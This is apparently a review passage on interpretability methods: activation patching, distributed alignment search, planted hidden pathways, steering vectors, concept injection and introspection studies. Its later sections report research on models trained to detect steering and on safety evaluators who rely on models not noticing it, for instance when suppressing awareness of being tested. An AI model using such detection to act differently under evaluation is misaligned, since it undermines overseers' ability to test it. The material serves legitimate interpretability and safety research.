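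Replacing a whole component avoids mixing coordinates within it, but the component then reflects one input while the rest of the network reflects another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Researchers can patch an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run (*noising*) or from the clean prompt into a corrupted run (*denoising*). If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, noising one has no effect because the other can still produce the answer, but denoising one restores it. If the model needs both components, noising one prevents the right answer and denoising one has no effect.

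Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two effects the *interaction*. They prove that it is at most the product of how far the component's output moved, how far the rest of the network's contribution moved, and how curved the later computation is. Noising and denoising therefore agree more when the prompts are similar. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On a task about names, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

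### When divergence is harmful

A patched activation can differ from every natural one without affecting the result. To describe such cases, Grant and colleagues define the *behavioural null-space*. If ψ is the rest of the network's computation and X is a set of activations, the null-space contains every change v that never alters the output:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

For example, the next layer's weights may map some direction to zero. Moving an activation along that direction doesn't undermine a claim about the network's output, but it may undermine a claim about a single neuron inside ψ, because a change can affect several neurons and cancel out before it reaches the output.

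Grant and colleagues call divergence *pernicious* if it undermines a claim about how the network normally works by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. The table shows what happens when they add the mean difference between classes A and B to the two class-B activations.

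| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the decision to A, but in case 1 the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all natural inputs. Someone who recorded only the decisions would count both cases as equally good evidence.

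A possible safeguard is to move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations and check whether the decision stays the same. In case 1 it doesn't, and Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original change. But in this network both patched activations move to the same point, midway between the two natural ones, where the sum is zero. The safeguard therefore also rules out case 2, even though that patch worked through a unit that class A normally uses.

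Hidden pathways can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third class, C, to the network. The patched case 1 still gives A when the signal is weak, but it gives C when the signal is 0.9, although no natural input would produce C at that level. Researchers are more likely to notice such a change if their tests are more varied, but they can't try every context.

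Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Both patches support the claim that adding this vector can make the network answer A, and unit 3 is no objection to that claim. But the patch in case 1 is no evidence that the network normally recognises class A by this route. Grant and colleagues argue that no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

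### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues had already described a hidden pathway that can mislead researchers who patch a single direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is always zero, although it would affect the output if it changed, so only the third carries x to the output.

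Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5 along a direction made of equal parts of the first and second units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by using variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second one, although the direction appears to carry the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is giving something to the other person, so the right next word is "Mary". The model uses information about which name comes first, but earlier work had found that the MLP layer they examined contributed little to the task. They used DAS to find a direction in that layer and patched it to make the model give the wrong name. They measured the effect by the percentage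 reduction in the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100 per cent, the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

| What they patched | Reduction in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
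| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself, while the residual-stream direction's effect hardly depended on such a part. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. They therefore expect misleading directions in most MLP layers between two components that exchange a variable. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every component's output must pass through, and confirming a result with other kinds of experiment.

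Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common but see them as facts about how networks distribute information, not as illusions. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a poor test, because it can reject a good explanation. They applied the test to the copying network's third unit, which carries the input. With a source of 5 and a target of 1, patching the remaining part gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

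That number depends on whether the researcher rescales the direction. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the patching formula for a single direction assumes a length of 1. The third unit and the misleading direction both pass the test with an output of 5 if they are rescaled to that length, and both fail without rescaling, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. The test therefore can't distinguish them in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden coordinates of their example would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one.

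Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the GPT-2 patch barely worked. It changed 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a null result. A large reduction in log-odds can also mean little. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three patches of similar strength would together reliably change it.

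The result with random weights is the most persuasive part of Makelov and colleagues' case because it shows that a patch can succeed without reflecting anything the layer learned. Their example is less worrying in practice because the MLP direction had low accuracy, so a researcher who required most answers to change would have rejected it. The example doesn't show whether a direction with high accuracy can also work through a dormant pathway.

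### Choosing better replacement values

Some researchers try to avoid unnatural states by choosing replacement values more carefully. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces an activation with one from another input that the hypothesis being tested treats as equivalent. Each replacement is therefore natural by itself, but the combination of replacements may not be.

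Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the value that does the least extra damage. They distinguish two effects of replacing a component's activation. *Deletion* removes information about the current input, which is what a researcher wants when measuring the component's importance. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the rest of the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. To minimise spoofing, they replace the component's activation with a single constant a*, found by gradient descent:

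a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the altered and the original outputs

The optimal constant contains no information about the current input, so if another uninformative replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. For the median component on the names task in GPT-2, the optimal constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as replacing activations with zero, 33.0 per cent as much as using the average activation, and 17.7 per cent as much as using an activation from a random input. Most of the importance measured with those common methods was therefore an artefact of the replacement value.

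Optimal ablation shows how well the model can do without a component, but not which variable the component carries. Li and Janson choose the replacement constant for its effect on the output, so it doesn't have to be a natural activation. It could compensate for the missing component through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to change how researchers train DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the values the patched activation should have. For example, if a patch should produce a plural subject and leave the tense as it was, they average activations from sentences with plural subjects and that tense. With h_CL as this average, they add the *counterfactual latent loss* to the usual training loss:

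L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

Total loss = ε × L_CL + L_DAS

L_DAS rewards the predicted answer, L_CL pulls the patched activation towards the natural average, and ε sets the balance between them. On a Llama-based language model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of L_CL alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for ordinary DAS.

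The new loss also improved accuracy when Grant and colleagues applied the learned coordinates to classes they hadn't used in training. However, this result came from small synthetic networks, and the loss reduces all divergence, whether or not it is harmful. A patch could move closer to the natural average and still activate a hidden pathway.

### Checking whether a patched activation looks natural

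Researchers often defend a patch by showing that the altered activation resembles natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for steering, patching and added noise in Google's Gemma 3. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original lengths. But about 95 per cent of pairs of natural activations from different trials had a similarity of at least 0.997, so 0.99 isn't clearly within the natural range. Cosine similarity also barely separates one trial from another, so it may miss differences that affect the model's behaviour. A stronger defence is that similar disturbances at other token positions did not have the same effect.

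*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The library flags patched activations that lie far from natural ones, adjusting for how much natural activations vary in each direction. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. A patch that changes exactly the right variable should also have a large effect, so the library could label a good experiment pernicious.

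Until recently, nobody could test how well such checks work, because researchers don't know which successful patches in a real model used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their two main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

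Each planted pathway has 24 units in a layer after the patched one. Liu and Chen set every unit's threshold slightly above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so the units stay at zero on those prompts and the model's answers don't change. If a patch pushes the later layer past a unit's threshold, the unit fires and pushes the output towards one of the two answers. To test whether a successful patch depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switched them off and ran the patch again. If the answer changed back, the patch had worked through the wrong mechanism.

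There were four kinds of pathway:

- *Silent* pathways consist of new units that write directly to the output.
- *Hijack* pathways add extra input to one existing neuron.
- *Distributed* pathways spread that input over 64 neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so that only their combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen tested whether detectors could identify successful patches that worked through the wrong mechanism, using 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. They tried two measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations (local PCA). Their AUROCs ranged from 0.20 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, both measures were below chance for every model and every kind of pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie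 closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the model's decision after a small, ordinary-looking change, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The same distances did better, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.84, when the researchers included failed patches and looked for any that relied mainly on a planted pathway. Distance can help identify strange interventions in general, but it fails among the successful ones, which researchers draw their conclusions from.

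A method from Grant and colleagues was also unreliable, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. It adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

### Testing the later computation

Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the patch. It works in four steps:

1. Run natural prompts through the model and record the range of each later MLP neuron separately for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at either end.
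2. Run the patched model and note its answer.
3. Repeat the patched run, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for natural runs with that answer. Apply these limits layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
4. Measure how much the model's preference for its answer falls, and divide the fall by the typical preference in natural runs.

They call this score the *hidden-pathway contribution*. Suppose natural runs typically favour the right pronoun by 4 units of log-odds, and a patched run favours "she" by 3. If clamping the neurons makes the patched run favour "he" by 1, the loss is 4, and dividing it by the natural preference of 4 gives a score of 1. If the run still favours "she" by 2.8 after clamping, the score is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A change that doesn't affect what later layers compute scores zero, however unnatural the patched activation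 is.

For silent, hijack and distributed pathways, the test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. The result for silent pathways is the least impressive because their natural range is zero. Clamping them to that range is almost the same as switching them off, and Liu and Chen defined the right answer by switching them off.

In-range pathways are a harder test because each individual neuron stays within its range. For these pathways, Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping them.

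| Model and task | Nearest natural activation | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
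| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helps all three larger models, but it leaves Qwen at about chance on pronouns. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which of these rows it resembles.

Results for a single configuration also vary a good deal. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. They therefore report results only as averages over many configurations.

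### Why trained patches are at greater risk

DAS is especially likely to use a hidden pathway because gradient descent favours any direction that produces the desired answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on the planted units. For verbs, the share ranged from under 1 to 7 per cent in GPT-2 and from 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. GPT-2's own mechanism for verbs seems to have been easy enough for gradient descent to use.

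On pronouns, DAS succeeded in about 90 per cent of GPT-2 cases, and about 90 per cent or more of those successes came through the planted pathways. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a direction belongs to the model's own mechanism. However, the researchers designed the pathways to be available, so these rates don't show how often DAS goes wrong in unaltered models.

On GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in the layers after the patch, where Grant and colleagues' loss does not apply. In the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on visible planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent.

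The penalty helped only when DAS could use the model's own mechanism. In another version, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions in which natural activations vary most and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This *restricted DAS* is a check because, if the excluded directions contain the real variable, any success should come from elsewhere. On the pronoun task, the penalty made such successes less frequent, but 92 to 100 per cent of the remaining ones still relied on the visible planted pathways.

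### Successful patches in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways, on tasks that included the names task Makelov and colleagues had used. They flagged a successful patch if its score was above 1, which means that clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. For full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, they flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

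Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen, where the researchers flagged 49 of 154 successes on the verb task when they excluded one main direction and 47 of 155 when they excluded four, or about 30 per cent each time. On the pronoun task, they flagged 12 to 14 per cent. All the flagged cases came from patches at the final token. In these cases, the patch pushed neurons outside their usual range, though the same neurons are active in natural runs.

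These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because they can't be confirmed without planted units to switch off. Clamping may also exaggerate a patch's dependence on unnatural activity if later layers react to the clamping itself. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS with one main direction excluded produced 2,232 successes, and the test flagged none. Liu and Chen think the real variable there probably extends beyond a few main directions, so DAS could still find it. Success with restricted directions therefore doesn't by itself indicate a hidden pathway.

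As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The threshold flagged 80 to 94 per cent of those that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates in unmodified models therefore suggest that standard patches there do not often depend on neurons outside their natural range. But even if every success depended on an unnatural combination of activations that were each within range, the test could still have flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the successes.

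The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models it covers only every second MLP layer. It could miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention or an earlier token, even if that pathway pushes individual units far outside their natural range.

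## Steering, and models that detect or resist it

Patching takes its replacement values from another run of the model, so at least those values occur naturally. Steering may produce activations that never occur naturally, because the researcher chooses how far to push them and often keeps pushing while the model writes. Interpretability researchers use steering to test whether a direction controls some behaviour, and a few have begun to use it to test whether a model can report what is in its own activations. In both cases, the model may respond to the push itself by reporting it or counteracting it.

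### Building and adding a steering vector

The usual recipe is the difference of averages behind mean-difference patching, taken at one layer:

v = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent)

While the model runs, each activation h at that layer then becomes

h′ = h + α × v

where α is the strength. To get a vector for a single concept, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took the activation that follows a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words.

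Suppose activations have two coordinates, the average for other words is (1, 2), and the activation for bread is (3, 2). The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it to the average at strength 1 gives the activation for bread, but strength 4 gives (9, 2), and perhaps no prompt about bread produces a first coordinate of 9. Low strengths may have no effect, and high strengths make the model's output incoherent. Strengths from different studies aren't comparable, because some researchers keep the vector's original length while others rescale it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, a strength of 1 means the added vector is as long as the activation it is added to.

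The layer where a steering vector is added determines how much computation can still act on it. A vector for bread added in a late layer may do little more than make the word "bread" more likely. If it is added earlier, later layers can combine it with other information.

If adding a vector makes a model agree with its users' mistakes, the direction can drive agreement. But the model may ordinarily agree for reasons that don't involve this direction. Adding the vector could work through a hidden pathway, or the difference of averages used to compute it could contain something besides agreement, such as a warmer tone. To show that the direction matters in ordinary use, Harding's test is needed on unsteered runs, where removing the information along the direction should make the model agree with mistakes less often.

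### The same method in different models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well steering methods work beyond the few models they were first tested on. The study used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 simple tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

They examined two kinds of vector meant to stand in for worked examples. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream. A *task vector* is an activation from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt with none. If the vector captures the task, the model should do as well with it as with the five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations that reached various fractions of the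 five-example accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are best cases, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the best result from a search over layers and, for function vectors, over strengths and numbers of heads. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. A third method, DoLa, adjusts the output by contrasting the last layer with an earlier one. It raised accuracy on one measure of truthfulness in only two of ten models and lowered it in three. The researchers looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and training but found no clear pattern.

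### Asking a model about an injected concept

Lindsey used a form of steering called *concept injection* to test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state. In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey adds a concept vector to the activations from just before this question until the end of the answer.

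A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and reported an injection before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model reported one, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent.

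The useful range of strengths was narrow. Of the four that Lindsey tried (1, 2, 4 and 8), 2 and 4 worked best. Weaker injections mostly went unreported. With stronger ones, the concept dominated the reply, and a model injected with "vegetables" replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At strengths in between, a model could mention the concept while denying that it had detected one. The 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes a reply in which a model injected with "ocean" denies detecting anything and then adds that the ocean remains calm.

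The results also depend on how the question is worded. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

### The prefilled word

Lindsey's next experiment combines steering with a prefill. The model reads a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and must immediately say which word it thinks of. The researcher prefills an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude models typically say it was an accident.

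In the other version of the experiment, the researcher adds the vector for bread to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled answer. The visible conversation stays the same. Opus 4.1 is much more likely to say that it meant the word, and it invents a reason why bread came to mind. In one case the reason was so odd that the model then took it back.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept reduced disavowals more than injecting an unrelated one, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. Injecting the matching concept later, on the words of the user's question, had no similar effect. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that thinking about bread while answering makes the model more willing to defend "bread". The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, at a layer slightly past the middle of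 the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, which suggests a different mechanism.

Either intervention alone would reveal little about how a model normally works. A model that disowns "bread" may only have reread the conversation and seen that bread has nothing to do with a painting. A model with a bread vector in its activations is in a state that wouldn't occur in normal use. The combination is informative because it separates what the model was about to say from what it said. When a model writes its own answer, the word comes from its own prediction, so a researcher can't tell whether the model compares the two. The prefill makes them differ, and the injection makes them match again by changing the earlier activations instead of the text. Since the verdict changes while the text stays the same, the model must be using those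 activations to judge whether the word was its own.

It is less certain that the activations contain an *intention*. The altered activations could represent an earlier plan to say "bread", or they could just make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the model infers, when asked, that "bread" would have been a sensible reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which shows that the injection had not overwritten the text. But the injection could still have made the model associate the sentence with bread.

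G. and Lindsey's later cache experiments on Llama partly address this problem. The replacement activations came from another ordinary run, so the comparison between output and earlier activations doesn't depend on anything peculiar to concept vectors. But Llama seemed to check its answer against the stored request only when someone asked, which is a more modest ability than remembering a plan.

### Correct reports that bypass the state

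An injection can also cause a correct report without the model recognising anything, a problem known as *causal bypassing*. In Lindsey's example, someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that favour the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the stimulation then supplies "love". The injection caused an accurate report, but the model had registered nothing about its own state before it produced the word.

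This is why the experiment starts with a yes-or-no question. A vector for bread makes "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-authored, treats detection as the more interesting result for the same reason.

Injection might still make a model answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed this kind of control in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026). Injections raised its score for "yes" on factual questions as well as on the question about injected thoughts, so its yes to the latter is weak evidence that it detected an injection.

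Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls closer to the original prompt. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At one setting that was good for detection, Qwen also said in 29 per cent of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, a steered model reported an injection into *another* model about as often as one into itself. Detection of injected thoughts exceeded all these rates only at certain layers, so part of the raw detection rate comes from the models' readiness to affirm strange claims.

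Another design asks the model where the injection is instead of whether there was one, so a general tendency to say yes can't raise its score. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, three small open models had to choose which of ten positions in the text contained the injection, and all three did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Writing the concept's name at one of the positions, instead of injecting the concept, left accuracy low.

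### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without access to what it is. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 74.8 per cent of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. A mechanism that read the injected content should have produced near misses, such as "cake" for "bread", but the wrong guesses were not related to the injected concept in this way.

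Their other experiments further separate detecting an injection from naming the concept. When they steered Qwen only while it read the prompt, it detected injections almost as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. The correct names had evidently come partly from steering during the answer, the bypass described in the "love" example. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply and correct ones later, up to 43 words in, perhaps because the vector's effect takes time to override the model's default guess.

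Other models also report injections more often than they name the injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61 per cent of concept injections and 9 per cent of injections in random directions, but named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials. It named the concept more often (8.7 per cent) when it was steered and asked a question that didn't mention thoughts. Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, named the right concept more often when asked about its thoughts.

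It is harder to settle whether models detect injections by accessing an internal state or by inference. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued for direct access, because at some layers models reported injections into themselves far more often than injections into another model. They have since lost confidence in this argument because the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, and detection also fell when they asked the first-person question in an equally long prompt. When they instead shortened the prompt about the other model, the gap shrank but often didn't close. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that even a model that detects injections accurately may only be sensitive to irregular activations, which it reports without representing them as its own state.

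The best reply so far comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which traces the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. Features soon after the injected layer respond to pushes in many directions and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer no. The researchers also took pairs of easily detected concepts and steered with the difference between the two vectors, in each direction. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both directions triggered detection. This could not happen if detection depended only on how far a vector pointed in a "yes" direction, so the mechanism does more than bias the model toward answering yes. The findings are also compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's view, since naming the concept relied largely on other components in later layers.

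### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. The model wrote coherently at low injection strengths but did not report the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in incoherent text. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to detect injected concepts depends on how Anthropic trains its models.

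Lederman and Mahowald's results for the same model suggest a less dramatic explanation, which is that the failed attempt may have injected concepts at layers where Llama rarely names them. They found the most detection at layer 30, where Llama reported 31.7 per cent of injections and named the concept in 12.9 per cent of trials. The failed attempt used layer 84 of 126 and, in further tests, layers 70, 90 and 100. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama named the concept correctly in only 0.7 per cent of trials. If that were the true success rate, 400 trials would yield about three successes on average, and none about 6 per cent of the time.

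The two studies also calculated detection rates differently. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent answers, which raises their rates, and reported results only for steering strengths at which peak detection reached at least 25 per cent. The failed attempt used two concepts instead of 821 and ran the model at reduced numerical precision. It shows that settings modelled on those that work for Claude do not work for Llama, but Llama may still be able to detect steering.

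### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report steering. The training data covered 500 concepts and included clean runs, random noise and prompts that hinted at the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts. None of the seven gave a false alarm on clean runs.

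They explain why this should be learnable with a standard result from signal detection. If natural activations vary around their mean with covariance Σ, the ratio of signal to noise is

SNR = α × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

An injected vector is easier to detect if it is long or points in a direction along which activations normally vary little. Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 2 along that direction and the injected vector has length 4. A detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would catch about 37 per cent of injections. Doubling the vector's length would raise this to about 95 per cent. After training, Gemma 2 9B showed a similarly sharp threshold, detecting 0, 56 and 94 per cent of injections at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2.

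The trained models detected vectors from other extraction methods if the vectors pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, with a cosine above 0.6, but missed nearly all the others. They therefore do not detect steering in general, and an evaluator could still steer such a model unnoticed by choosing a different kind of vector.

Detecting steering did not help the models resist it either. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, before and after the training.

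| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Steered to the wrong answer before | Steered to the wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Part of the increase comes from how the test counts failures. At high steering strengths, the untrained models often produced gibberish, which doesn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training itself also damaged the models. Gemma's score on a mathematics test fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 per cent. A comparison with models trained for an unrelated purpose would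 show how much of the weakness is specific to detection training.

Safety evaluators often steer models on the assumption that the models can't detect it, including when they try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Before this training, the seven models rarely reported steering, so the assumption may have been safe for them. It is less safe for larger models, some of which report injections without being trained to. Detection could also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it.

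### Models that return to the subject

Some models recover while they are still being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

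The researchers tuned the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1 per cent. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. Restarts were most common in a narrow range of strengths, where steering was strong enough to push the answer off topic but not to make it incoherent.

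To look for a cause, McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent. First attempts were about as good as before, and setting random features to zero did not reduce recovery. The 26 features therefore contribute to repeated attempts, but the rate without them was still about three quarters of the original.

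The model could have corrected itself without detecting the steering, because reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. When the researchers prefilled an *unsteered* Llama with that text, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. Its corrections succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about half for the steered model. Steering therefore makes it harder for the model to detect that it has gone off topic and to recover.

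The recovery after the restart is more surprising, because the vector is still pushing the model off topic. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance scale. Text with no helpful opening scored 8.7, continuations of an equally long on-topic passage scored 30.4, and text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. They infer that relevant context explains only about half of the recovery. But they counted an answer as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the 54.5 may be high partly because they had selected successful corrections. Sampling new continuations from the same corrections would be a fairer test.

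### What recovery means for null results

A model can recover from steering partway through an answer, so a researcher who sees little change in its answers may wrongly conclude that the steered direction is irrelevant to the behaviour. If a vector derails the opening of all 100 answers, but the model returns to the subject by the end of 80 of them, a judge who grades only the endings will report an effect of 20 per cent, even though the vector affected every answer. Inserted sentences raise the same problem, since a model can reject one after being briefly influenced by it.

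Models openly recover from steering too rarely for this to explain most weak effects. Even Llama-3.3-70B did so in only 3.8 per cent of steered answers, or 14.8 per cent when it was instructed to get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic. McKenzie and colleagues counted only restarts that the model announced, so silent recovery could be more common.

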